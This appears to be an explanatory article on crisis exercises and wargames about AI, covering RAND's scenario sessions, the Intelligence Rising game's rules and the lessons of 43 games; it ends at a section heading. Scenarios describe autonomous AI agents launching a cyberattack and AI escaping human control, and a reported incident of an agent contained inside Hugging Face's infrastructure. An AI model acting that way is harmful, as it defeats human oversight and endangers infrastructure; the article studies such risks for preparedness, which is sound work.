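# Tabletop exercises and wargames about AI crises

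## What a crisis exercise is and how one is run

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency. Participants play officials, commanders or company executives, are told about a crisis, and work out together how they would respond. Armed forces have long trained officers this way, and by the 1960s strategists were running games about nuclear catastrophe. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks, governments and AI companies have applied the method to artificial intelligence. Their scenarios range from a cyberattack by software that nobody controls to a contest between the United States and China over the most powerful AI systems.

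The exercises take two main forms. In a tabletop exercise, participants say what they would do as a written crisis unfolds. In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, and there are usually opposing sides. A wargame therefore needs adjudication, in which a person, a rule or a roll of the dice settles the result of each action. *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020), a commentary from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, treats adjudication under rules as a defining part of a wargame.

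Practitioners use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "game" loosely. Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between states and AI companies, is described by its makers as a "tabletop exercise", although its players' decisions change the story. RAND has called its AI sessions "games", although its staff write the second half in advance. For anyone reading the results, the label is less useful than knowing whether the players' actions could have changed what they faced next.

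### From briefing to report

Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's AI scenarios, is run in a fairly typical way. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares security decisions for the US president. An expert briefs them on the crisis and takes questions. The facilitator, who here also plays the National Security Advisor, then leads them in discussing their goals, their options and the possible consequences.

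Partway through, participants receive an inject, which is new information that changes the situation. In the RAND session, they spend the first turn responding to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. This inject is the same whatever the group decided earlier, so nobody has to adjudicate the effects of those decisions. The session takes two hours, and at the end the facilitator asks how the first response looks in hindsight. Other designers use several injects. In a session that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes, participants began with ambiguous intelligence about an incident at an AI company, then learned of signs of foreign interference and of weaknesses in infrastructure.

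The after-action report, which describes what happened and what people learned, comes later. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched compare the notes from several runs of the exercise, each with one group. They look for the issues on which decisions depended, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the playbooks (response plans prepared before a crisis) that would have helped. This involves some interpretation. Smith and colleagues say that notetakers also track needs that the discussion only implied, so the final list may include a capability that no participant explicitly asked for.

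In the wargame Intelligence Rising, teams commit to their actions without seeing one another's, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. If players might doubt the facilitator's neutrality, designers can give this job to a "white cell", one or more people who take part only as adjudicators. Other designers use a matrix, a grid for weighing each action by the resources behind it.

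### Three sizes of game

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, who made Intelligence Rising, sort games by size in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The smallest is the decision game, in which participants read a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their answers. It descends from British practice in the Second World War.

| | Decision game | Tabletop exercise | Multi-day wargame |
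| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to play | One to two hours | Longer; Intelligence Rising averages about four and a half hours | Days, sometimes more than a week |
| Preparation | Least of the three | More | Months, up to a year or longer |
| Adjudication | Usually none, or outcomes fixed in advance | Often the facilitator alone, sometimes with a matrix | Often a white cell, with many facilitators and notetakers |
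| What it yields | Decisions and the reasons for them; a first survey of possible scenarios | A simplified version of a complex crisis; often used for teaching | The most detailed picture of how many actors affect one another |

More time allows more detail, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not think the biggest game is always the right one. On their scale, RAND's two-hour sessions are closer to decision games than to tabletop exercises, regardless of what RAND calls them. Because the sessions are short, RAND can repeat them far more often than anyone would repeat a week-long wargame that takes a year to plan. Girven, writing for RAND when its first AI after-action report came out, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated page, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

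A two-hour exercise captures only first reactions. A group has time to agree that Washington should call Beijing, but not to play out what happens when Beijing stalls, the Treasury objects and the story leaks.

### What a game is for

Size matters less to the value of the evidence than purpose does. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguished four purposes for policy games in 2020, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

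- *Exploring a system.* Experts play so that designers can learn how they think a problem works and how it might develop.
- *Comparing conditions.* Groups face decisions under different circumstances, and the designers look for the circumstances that change what people choose.
- *Finding new options.* Players search for courses of action that break with current policy.
- *Evaluating players.* Observers judge what participants do against a standard, for instance whether a company's staff followed their own incident plan.

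All four are ways of collecting information. A fifth use is teaching, which is the main purpose of Intelligence Rising, though its makers also think the game is useful for exploring possible futures.

These purposes require different designs. Comparing runs requires keeping everything the same except one condition. RAND's team made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs to sharpen the discussion, which is reasonable for exploring a problem but makes it harder to work out later why one group decided differently from another. Searching for new options requires a lot of variation. Bartels, in an essay on games in military education, points to the US Naval War College between the world wars, whose games influenced the tactics of the Pacific war. The new ideas there came from years of repeated play with altered scenarios, roles and rules, and from a permanent staff who did research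 between games. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, organisations short of time tend to reuse old designs, which may be fine for teaching but eventually produces fewer new ideas.

Teaching games are the easiest to misread, because their designers know beforehand what they want players to learn. Suppose a game is designed to teach that racing to build AI is dangerous. If its players race into disaster, they may well have learned the lesson, but the outcome does not show that real governments would do the same, because the designers' choices helped shape it. Bartels also warns that open role-playing games can leave players with false beliefs that play has strongly reinforced.

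Even a game that suits its purpose does not produce findings about the world. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a guide for officials who commission games, says that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while narrow ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Both still need testing by other means. Schwabe's *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (1994) says that gaming is not a method for solving problems and that a good game produces understanding.

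### Where RAND's method came from

RAND's AI exercises were inspired by a study of nuclear proliferation that the US Air Force funded just after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) aimed to find out how Washington's policy community was thinking about the spread of nuclear weapons. It brought together 239 people, including military officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists, for four series of exercises set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia.

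Teams of six to 12 acted as advisers to the president, and each exercise had three steps. On "the day of", a critical change upset the nuclear status quo, and the team wrote the president a memo on what to do. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and the team wrote a second memo. Then the exercise went back months or years to "the day before", and the team considered which policies, if adopted at that point, would make the crisis less likely or less harmful.

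Millot and colleagues rejected several other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They could not draw a random sample for a questionnaire, and they feared that percentages would look more precise than they were. They also decided against a two-sided game, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power, because each session might develop differently and they could no longer compare what participants proposed. The method they chose keeps the proposals comparable by leaving out an opponent who reacts. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but claimed no statistical weight for the results. In Bartels's terms, the exercise explored a system, which in this case was largely the participants' opinions.

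RAND then applied the method to information warfare, meaning attacks on computer networks and the services that depend on them. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, ran a scenario about a conflict with Iran six times between January and June 1995. They thought the format suited a subject that was very new and too technical for most policymakers, since the exercise educated participants while it gathered their views. Doing both at once is convenient, but it muddles two of the purposes above. Participants' sense of the size of the problem almost always shifted during a session, which the researchers compared to their own experience of seeing more hard problems without solutions the longer they worked on the subject. The exercise could not show whether participants were learning something true about networks or reacting to several hours in a frightening scenario.

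### Why rehearse AI crises

AI in 2025 looked much like information warfare in 1995, in that it was new and technical and had few precedents. RAND's exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all intellectual work at human level or above. Some writers define AGI as human-level performance on every intellectual task, and others stress the ability to move quickly beyond human level. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, require only that AI match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work.

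Three other terms recur in the scenarios. Loss of control is when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Race dynamics are the pressure on companies or states to develop AI faster, and with less care, because rivals are doing so. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI leaders must either slow down and fall behind or press on and risk loss of control. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so they are an obvious target for spies.

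Smith and colleagues argue for rehearsing crises because the effects of AGI could be very large, but nobody can say what form they will take. They think the US government is therefore unlikely to deal with these effects mainly through rules made in advance, and that policy will more probably develop as crises and incidents force it to respond. Officials can still prepare by working out beforehand what they would need to know, which tools they would want and which plans they would use.

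Some company executives also seem to expect regulation to follow a catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that they see no chance of regulation passing now and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. They have a stake in those laws. Exercises based on this expectation have a limitation, because a scenario that opens with the crisis under way cannot test whether earlier rules would have prevented it. The "day before" step was meant to raise that question, but RAND's AI exercises include an equivalent only in some runs.

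Precedents are also beginning to appear. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the episode, which involved OpenAI models, as an early indication of the loss of control that the institute had been rehearsing since 2025.

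### Chronology

Gruetzemacher and colleagues date the origin of the game Intelligence Rising to 2018 but its first role-play to 2017.

- **July 2017:** Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, try out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy.
- **September 2019:** A design workshop in Oxford turns the role-play into the first structured version of Intelligence Rising.
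- **April 2020:** The team begins testing an online version.
- **September 2020 to July 2024:** Three facilitators run the 43 games whose lessons they later publish.
- **June 2024:** More than 50 experts from government and industry spend four hours on the first US federal simulation of an AI attack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).
- **Spring 2025:** RAND begins its four runs of Robot Insurgency.
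- **April and June 2025:** The Institute for Security and Technology runs tabletop exercises on loss of control at a leading AI company.
- **October 2025:** RAND publishes its report on Robot Insurgency, in the same year as the one on a race to AGI by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*.
- **April 2026:** RAND publishes the results of ten exercises with 119 participants on an AI-generated virus, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.
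- **October 2026:** Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe.

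## How Intelligence Rising is played

In Intelligence Rising, two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies compete to build the most powerful AI. A game takes an afternoon and covers roughly a decade of imagined history. The teams work toward "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for the most advanced AI in the game, which would have effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The designers have rebuilt the game several times since 2017, so the rules vary somewhat between versions.

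### From free role-play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Shahar Avin's institute.

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) explain in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* why they kept using role-play. They thought AI met all the conditions that suit the method: several organisations affect one another, nobody has a clear list of options, big changes are likely and the decision-makers are in conflict. They also cite forecasting experiments in which experts and novices alike did badly when asked to predict the outcome of a conflict by imagining themselves in the other side's position. Groups who acted out the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Those conflicts had known outcomes,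 though, and nobody can yet check a game about the 2030s in the same way.

For two years the role-play had almost no rules. Avin and colleagues held more than 30 events, each with three to 70 participants. Players usually had a say in their roles, and could be presidents, generals, heads of robotics companies, academics, campaigners or officials of the EU or the UN. They could attempt anything they had time for. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, and between turns the facilitator told everyone how the world had changed. Players were supposed to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

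In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, and play reached the year 2035. By then, unemployment was 17.1%, a universal basic income kept most people content, and China was preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

Players enjoyed these games, but the designers found it hard to see patterns across them, and the results depended heavily on what the facilitator believed about AI. The 2019 Oxford workshop introduced fixed teams and a set system for AI research. The eight roles were the president and defence chief of the United States, their counterparts in China, and the chief executive and head of the AI laboratory at both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Chinese company Tencent. Players received sheets describing their character and organisation.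 According to CSER, the added structure made sessions more consistent, opened the game to a wider range of players and required less expertise from facilitators.

The game then moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, using Google Slides and the chat service Discord. This version added formal win and loss conditions and a simpler research system. When groups began meeting in person again, some played it around a table on laptops and phones, which the designers prefer to playing online. Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or answer emails, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that teams in the same room make more creative moves. Facilitators also find it easier to follow the story in person than across many video calls and private messages.

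In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on the growing research into governing frontier AI, the most advanced models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used it from their study of 43 games, so their published lessons come from games without it.

### The versions in use

CSER lists five versions: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, and two free-form role-plays, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. So the free-form method of 2017 still exists alongside the structured game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the board game, in which players sit around a table with cards and dice. A shortened version takes about three hours, but Gruetzemacher said attempts to make the game shorter had not worked.

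In 2024 the game's makers transferred it to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, which now runs it. Brammer, Vora and colleagues report in *Science 2030* that more than 250 people have taken part so far. That count probably leaves out some sessions, since 43 games with the usual eight to 12 players would total well over 300 people. Brammer and colleagues worked with the charity on a spin-off for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The spin-off, also called Science 2030, explores how AI may affect science and society. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a public session on the spin-off that June, with speakers from DeepMind, the charity and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

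### The parts of the game

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for briefing players, is the clearest short account of the rules. The teams in the slides are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. More recent games have used companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and large groups can add another company. A team usually has two or three members.

Each turn covers two years and takes about half an hour. According to the slides, the plan is for four to six turns, but CSER says that games often span 10 to 14 years, which would be five to seven turns. In each turn, team members first talk among themselves and negotiate with other teams. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together.

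A team makes two kinds of move. It chooses two policy actions, such as a law, a military threat, a hiring campaign, a cyberattack or a treaty, which players describe in their own words. The game limits teams to two because leaders can't attend to everything. A government that uses both on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety. The team must also assign all of its AI researchers, called "talent", to projects every turn.

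Teams can keep moves secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. Under the rules in the slides, at least one of the two policy actions must be public.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances unlock others. The online version has two lanes, one for language and world modelling and the other for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, with either AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS) at the top. CAIS is a large collection of specialised systems that together could do what an AGI does.

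Every advance is a card with a reward. In the slides, the first level of the language lane includes a general language model, a piece of basic research that adds a point of talent. Two applications go with it. "Prompt continuation" is a product that adds a point to the budget, and "automated propaganda" is a capability that adds a point of soft power. Applications can also have harmful side effects, called "concerns", which are written in advance. Players can reduce a concern, but only by using actions they could have used for something else.

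Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. Hard power is military force, soft power is influence over opinion, talent and law, and cyber power is the ability to attack and defend computer networks. Teams use these resources to carry out policy actions, and the results raise or lower the scores.

The teams also share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. The 2019 version had a similar measure called "world chaos" for harms that no single team would count as its own, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

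A dice roll also determines who governs the United States, in an election held every two turns (four years of game time). Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in Washington tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game.

### Winning and losing

A team wins by safely developing AGI or CAIS, or by holding a three-point lead over the next highest score in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn. For example, if China's cyber power reaches 7 and nobody else has more than 4, the other teams have one turn to catch up, attack or negotiate before China wins.

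Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. The slides describe no victory that all four teams can share.

For most actions the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. If one success is enough, the chance of success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33% with one die, 56% with two, 70% with three and 80% with four. Each extra die would then help less than the one before, so a team might do better to spread its resources over several projects than to put everything into one.

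### An illustrative turn

The example below is an invented second turn, covering the game's third and fourth years, with global stability still at 7. For simplicity, a team rolls one die for each point it commits and needs at least one 5 or 6 to succeed. The 2019 version used one die per point of talent for research; applying that rule to policy actions is an assumption for this example.

| Team | Move and points committed | Throw | Result |
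| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Public: proposes compulsory safety tests for large AI models (3 soft power) | 2, 5, 3 | Congress passes the law |
| | Secret: breaks into Tencent's network to see its research (2 cyber power) | 1, 4 | The break-in fails |
| | Research: AI safety (2 talent) | 4, 1 | No progress |
| China | Public: campaigns for a treaty on military AI (2 soft power) | 3, 4 | Too few countries sign |
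| | Secret: pays Alphabet researchers to join Tencent (3 budget) | 6, 1, 5 | One point of talent moves |
| | Secret research: automated propaganda (2 talent) | 5, 1 | China gains 1 soft power |
| Alphabet | Public: opens a laboratory in London (2 budget) | 6, 3 | Alphabet gains 1 talent |
| | Public: advertises itself as the responsible AI company (2 soft power) | 2, 2 | Nobody is persuaded |
| | Secret research: second level of the language lane (4 talent) | 1, 3, 2, 5 | Alphabet reaches the second level |
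| Tencent | Public: offers cheap AI services to governments in Asia (2 budget) | 4, 5 | Tencent gains 1 soft power |
| | Secret: strengthens its network defences (1 cyber power) | 2 | No improvement |
| | Research: prompt continuation (3 talent) | 4, 2, 6 | Tencent gains 1 budget |

The dice leave several questions open. For example, they don't determine when in the two-year period Alphabet lost the researchers that China hired away. If they left before the research was finished, Alphabet should have rolled only three dice, and its success came from a 5 on the fourth. The facilitator rules that they left at the end of the period, so the success stands.

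Tencent might never have noticed the failed break-in, but the facilitator decides that its engineers traced it to Washington. Beijing protests, and global stability drops to 6. China's propaganda tool adds a concern to the game, loss of trust in the news, which a team may want to use an action to address next turn.

Since this is the second turn, the United States holds an election. The facilitator rolls a die, and the president's party loses. The American players now represent a new administration that campaigned against the safety tests, and the facilitator must decide whether the law survives until they can act.

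All four teams hear about the London laboratory, the safety law and the diplomatic row, but only Alphabet learns that it has reached the second level. The other three teams plan their next turn believing that no team has reached it.

### The final safety roll

Late in a game, one or more teams may be ready to deploy radically transformative AI. Each team that deploys it rolls separately for safety, and one failure spoils the outcome for everybody. If each roll succeeds with probability *p*, and the rolls are independent, the chance of a good ending when *n* teams deploy is *pⁿ*.

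If each system has a 0.7 chance of being safe, a roll of 1 to 7 on a ten-sided die means the system is safe. The 0.7 is an illustrative assumption, and the table also includes a more careful case of 0.9.

| Teams that deploy | Chance of a good ending if each roll succeeds with probability 0.7 | The same with probability 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Two | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Three | 0.34 | 0.73 |

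If each deployer has a 0.70 chance of success, the chance of a good ending with two deployers is 0.49. Three deployers would each need a chance of about 0.89 to match a single deployer's 0.70. A cautious team also can't protect itself from a hasty one. If the cautious team has a 0.9 chance of success and the hasty one 0.5, the chance of a good ending is 0.45.

These figures depend on two assumptions that people could reasonably dispute. One is that each system's safety is independent of the others'. Companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so their systems might well share the same flaws. In the extreme case, the systems would all be safe or all be unsafe, and the chance would stay at 0.70 however many teams deployed.

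The other assumption, that a safe system can't protect against an unsafe one, matters more. With three deployers, it means all three must succeed, and the chance of a good ending is about 0.34. If a single safe system could contain all the others, one success would be enough, and the chance would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. The game's designers had to choose between these assumptions, though nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

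### What the facilitator decides

Even in the structured game, a facilitator makes many of the important decisions, because players can try almost anything and no rulebook could cover every action. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators need considerable judgement to resolve policy actions and narrate events, and that the three of them did not always do it the same way. Their two examples are what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. Because safety is a matter of judgement, the value of *p* in the final roll may depend partly on who is running the session.

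A facilitator has to know something about AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, and has to make rulings on all of them within minutes. The three facilitators compared notes between games and made small changes to the rules and materials as they learned. This presumably made their rulings more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues used the debrief as a check on this. The facilitator revealed what had been secret, and players recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. CSER now evaluates sessions through surveys before and after play, observation during play, and the facilitator's assessment.

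### Who is not at the table

The facilitator also represents most of the world. Early trials included teams that did no advanced AI research, but the designers dropped them because, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they had little effect on how the game went. The outcome depends on who develops transformative AI and how safely, so a team with no researchers can only try to influence the teams that have them.

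The decision makes for a better game, since few people want to spend four hours watching others decide. It also builds in the assumption that two states and a few companies will settle the future of AI. The EU, smaller countries, courts, trade unions and voters can still appear, but only when a player appeals to them or the facilitator brings them in. The same goes for AI companies that nobody is playing. For example, if all four teams agree to stop developing more powerful AI, the facilitator can have those companies carry on.

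## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Three of the game's designers, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, facilitated 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They described the games in a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*, written with Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of them. The four report a lot of spying, broken promises and late regulation, and say that no team about to deploy the most advanced AI held back because it might be unsafe. Some of this behaviour came from the players, but the designers had more or less written some of it into the rules.

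### How the facilitators gathered their evidence

The study relies on memory more than on records. Facilitators were meant to complete a form after each game describing how the story had developed, and they did so for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each then worked alone to list answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's views. In a joint session, the three facilitators grouped their answers on an online whiteboard and agreed on a label for each group.

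Starting alone was sensible, since groups tend to settle on whatever somebody says first. But the three facilitators had been sharing lessons for years, and they admit that their reflections are not independent. They could also seldom check one another's memories, because, going by the article's list, a single facilitator ran 33 of the 43 games without the other two.

This is probably why so few of the findings have numbers, and the article uses phrases like "often" and "quite a few games" instead. People also remember dramatic events better, so a facilitator may remember a nuclear strike for years but forget a treaty that everybody kept. The forms could have supplied rough counts for 17 games, because facilitators used them to rank the presence of eleven themes, including espionage and military threats. The article doesn't report those rankings.

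### Who played

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI catastrophe. These games had 20 to 60 players who hadn't met before. The other 38 games were for existing groups.

| Type of group | Games |
| --- | --- |
| Think tank or non-governmental organisation | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
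| Training course outside a university | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Students and trainees account for 19 games and AI companies for four. The list includes no government, unless one is among the three "other" clients. Few of the people playing presidents and defence chiefs are likely to have had similar experience.

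In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. At least 39 games had some players from one group or the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players' knowledge of AI made the action more realistic. It may also have made it less realistic, because people who have read a lot about AI races may play out the story they expect.

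Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, though the facilitators doubt that this confidence made their portrayals more accurate. Even US citizens struggled when an election required them to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

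### How the games tended to go

In the first few turns, players mostly worried about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Catastrophic risks came up later.

The teams formed blocs by country. Those playing the Chinese government and Tencent sat at the same table for most of the game and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. US government players, by contrast, spent the early turns trying to win over the US companies, which often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games, a US company agreed, sometimes in secret, to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. US companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

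Espionage began early and continued throughout. In a typical move, China broke into Alphabet's network, watched its research and copied the results. China also bribed Chinese nationals working at Western AI companies. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and many victims found out only near the end. Theft did the most damage when one bloc led in cyber power and the other in AI research, which happened surprisingly often late in the game. A successful theft on the last turn could erase a lead that had taken a decade of game time to build.

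Companies spent a lot of time persuading governments, including the rival bloc's, that AI safety mattered. They then assigned most of their researchers to making AI more capable. Some ignored safety until the last turns, and others tried to get governments to pay for it. As deployment approached, companies hurried to do the missing safety research. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them anyway.

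Governments usually lagged behind companies. While companies pursued radically transformative AI or the automation of large numbers of jobs, some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules. The global stability score could fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. A few governments took strong action on AI safety early, but sometimes they then turned their attention elsewhere. AI became the deciding issue in a US presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

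Elections caused trouble in other ways. US teams sometimes used their actions just to help the president's party stay in power. If a Republican then replaced a Democrat, the US team often broke with the previous strategy on the next turn, and other countries could no longer rely on American promises. The sharpness of the break depended on how the players imagined the new president, which varied widely.

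Late in quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader. For example, China and Tencent might learn that Alphabet was close to radically transformative AI and launch a joint cyberattack to stop the project or steal it. Sometimes the attacker used troops, and in a few games it used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that war never improved the ending. It deprived the world of data centres, researchers and safety work, and it gave everyone a reason to deploy AI quickly. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese military seized the factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, mainly for the computing power. This slowed the American companies but did not stop them.

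Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. Usually at least one party cheated, and the cheater was a team with many AI researchers. Agreements that the two governments drafted in the last minutes of a game did no better and often ended in a cyberattack or a war.

### No team delayed deployment

In almost all the games, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly offered them the option of delaying. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

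This is the study's most important finding, and in some ways its most solid. A facilitator is more likely to remember correctly that something never happened than that it happened "often". The players can't have overlooked the option, because somebody had just pointed it out to them. If anything, they were unusually likely to take it, since many knew the arguments about AI safety well and in almost every game at least one team had made itself the champion of safety.

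How surprising the result is depends on what the players wanted. Suppose a team's system has a 70% chance of being safe now and a 90% chance after another turn of work. Assume also that the first deployment ends the game, and that a rival has a chance *r* of deploying first if the team waits. A team that cares only about winning has a 0.7 chance of doing so if it deploys now and a 0.9(1 − *r*) chance if it waits, so it should deploy now if *r* is more than about 22%.

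A team that wants a safe ending, whoever brings it about, has to consider how likely the rival's system is to be safe. If that chance is also 70%, waiting gives a 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.7*r* chance of a safe ending, which is never below 0.7, so the team should wait. If the team thinks the rival is careless and has only a 50% chance of building a safe system, waiting is worse once *r* is above one half. Real AI companies can make the same argument for pressing on, and it depends heavily on how little they trust their competitors.

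The players' behaviour fits both a desire to win and a sincere belief that the other side would be worse, and the study can't separate the two. The time limit also encouraged players to deploy, since anyone who waited at the end of a four-hour game might never get the chance. A real chief executive wouldn't face that cutoff, and would have to live with the consequences if the deployment went wrong.

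The finding is narrower than it may sound. Some games ended before anyone reached radically transformative AI, for instance because one team had gained a decisive lead in cyber power, and the article doesn't say how many teams faced the choice. A delay for some other reason might not have counted. In some games, players also paused AI development earlier, before anyone could build AGI or comprehensive AI services, and those games frequently went better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this caution "perhaps less realistic", but it suggests that players could stop while such systems were still some way off.

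### How much the rules explain

The article names the relevant rule or feature of the game for most of the patterns. It doesn't say how strongly each rule influenced the players, but a rough sorting is possible.

| How far the rules settle it | Pattern | Rule or feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly guaranteed | Companies outrun governments that don't act early | AI products create new problems, and a government has two actions a turn |
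| | China nationalises companies more easily than the United States | US attempts face extra checks |
| | Beijing is steadier than Washington | The US team faces elections |
| | The ending depends on luck | The final safety roll |
| Encouraged | Espionage | Secret moves and a score for cyber power |
| | Companies neglect safety until late | Safety research uses the same scarce researchers |
| | The losing side attacks | The victory conditions, and scores for soft, hard and cyber power |
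| | Treaty parties cheat | The facilitator asks each one in secret |
| Left open | Companies and governments form national blocs | Nobody tells the teams to combine |
| | Government policies lack imagination | Players can propose almost anything |
| | China takes safety seriously | The article names no rule |
| | No team delays deployment | The facilitator offers a delay |

The designers say they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems for states, unless governments took the initiative on regulation or foresight. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to make players think that progress could be quick and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. A falling stability score is therefore mostly a product of the design and is weak evidence about real legislatures.

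Players could have had their governments take the initiative, but mostly they didn't. The facilitators attribute this partly to a lack of inventiveness and conclude that governments need outside experts early. The study excluded games that used the policy tree, a chart of possible policies, but they would have been a useful comparison. If players who had the chart still acted late, a lack of ideas would be unlikely to be the main reason.

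Nationalisation is a clearer case. When the US government tries to take over a company, the facilitator may require a check for opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's fight in court. Suppose China needs one success on two dice, a chance of 56%. If the United States needs that and then a second success of the same difficulty, its chance is 31%. The difference is defensible, because Congress and the courts could obstruct a real takeover. But when Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that China generally managed its own path to safe AI better, largely because its companies were easier to nationalise, they are describing an advantage that the designers had largely built into the game.

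Similarly, elections decided by dice can replace the American leadership every four years of game time. The article describes no equivalent for China, so a Chinese team can follow one plan for a decade. The players chose what happened after an election, since no rule requires a new president to abandon an agreement.

When parties sign a treaty, the facilitator can ask each one privately whether it will comply or try to defect. Cheating is harder if the parties have put effort into verification. This optional procedure is justified, because a game in which everyone automatically kept their word would be useless for studying treaties, but it also suggests cheating to players who had never thought of it. The facilitators report "usually at least one defection," which is compatible with players who keep their promises four times out of five. If four parties sign and each has a 20% chance of defecting,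 independently of the others, the chance of at least one defection is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

The evidence on espionage is better because the designers had seen it in games before they wrote the rules. Avin and colleagues list espionage, secret research and the poaching of researchers among the topics that came up in the early free-form games, when no team had a cyber score, so the ideas evidently came from the players or the facilitator. The later rules probably made these activities more frequent. The designers limited the supply of AI researchers specifically to create competition, and the names of cards such as "autonomous cyber weapon" make their use fairly obvious.

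Attacks by the losing side result more from how teams win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is in effect another's loss. A team about to lose has no reason to hold back, because losing a war is no worse for it than losing the game without one, though a real government would be much worse off.

### How the facilitators changed their minds

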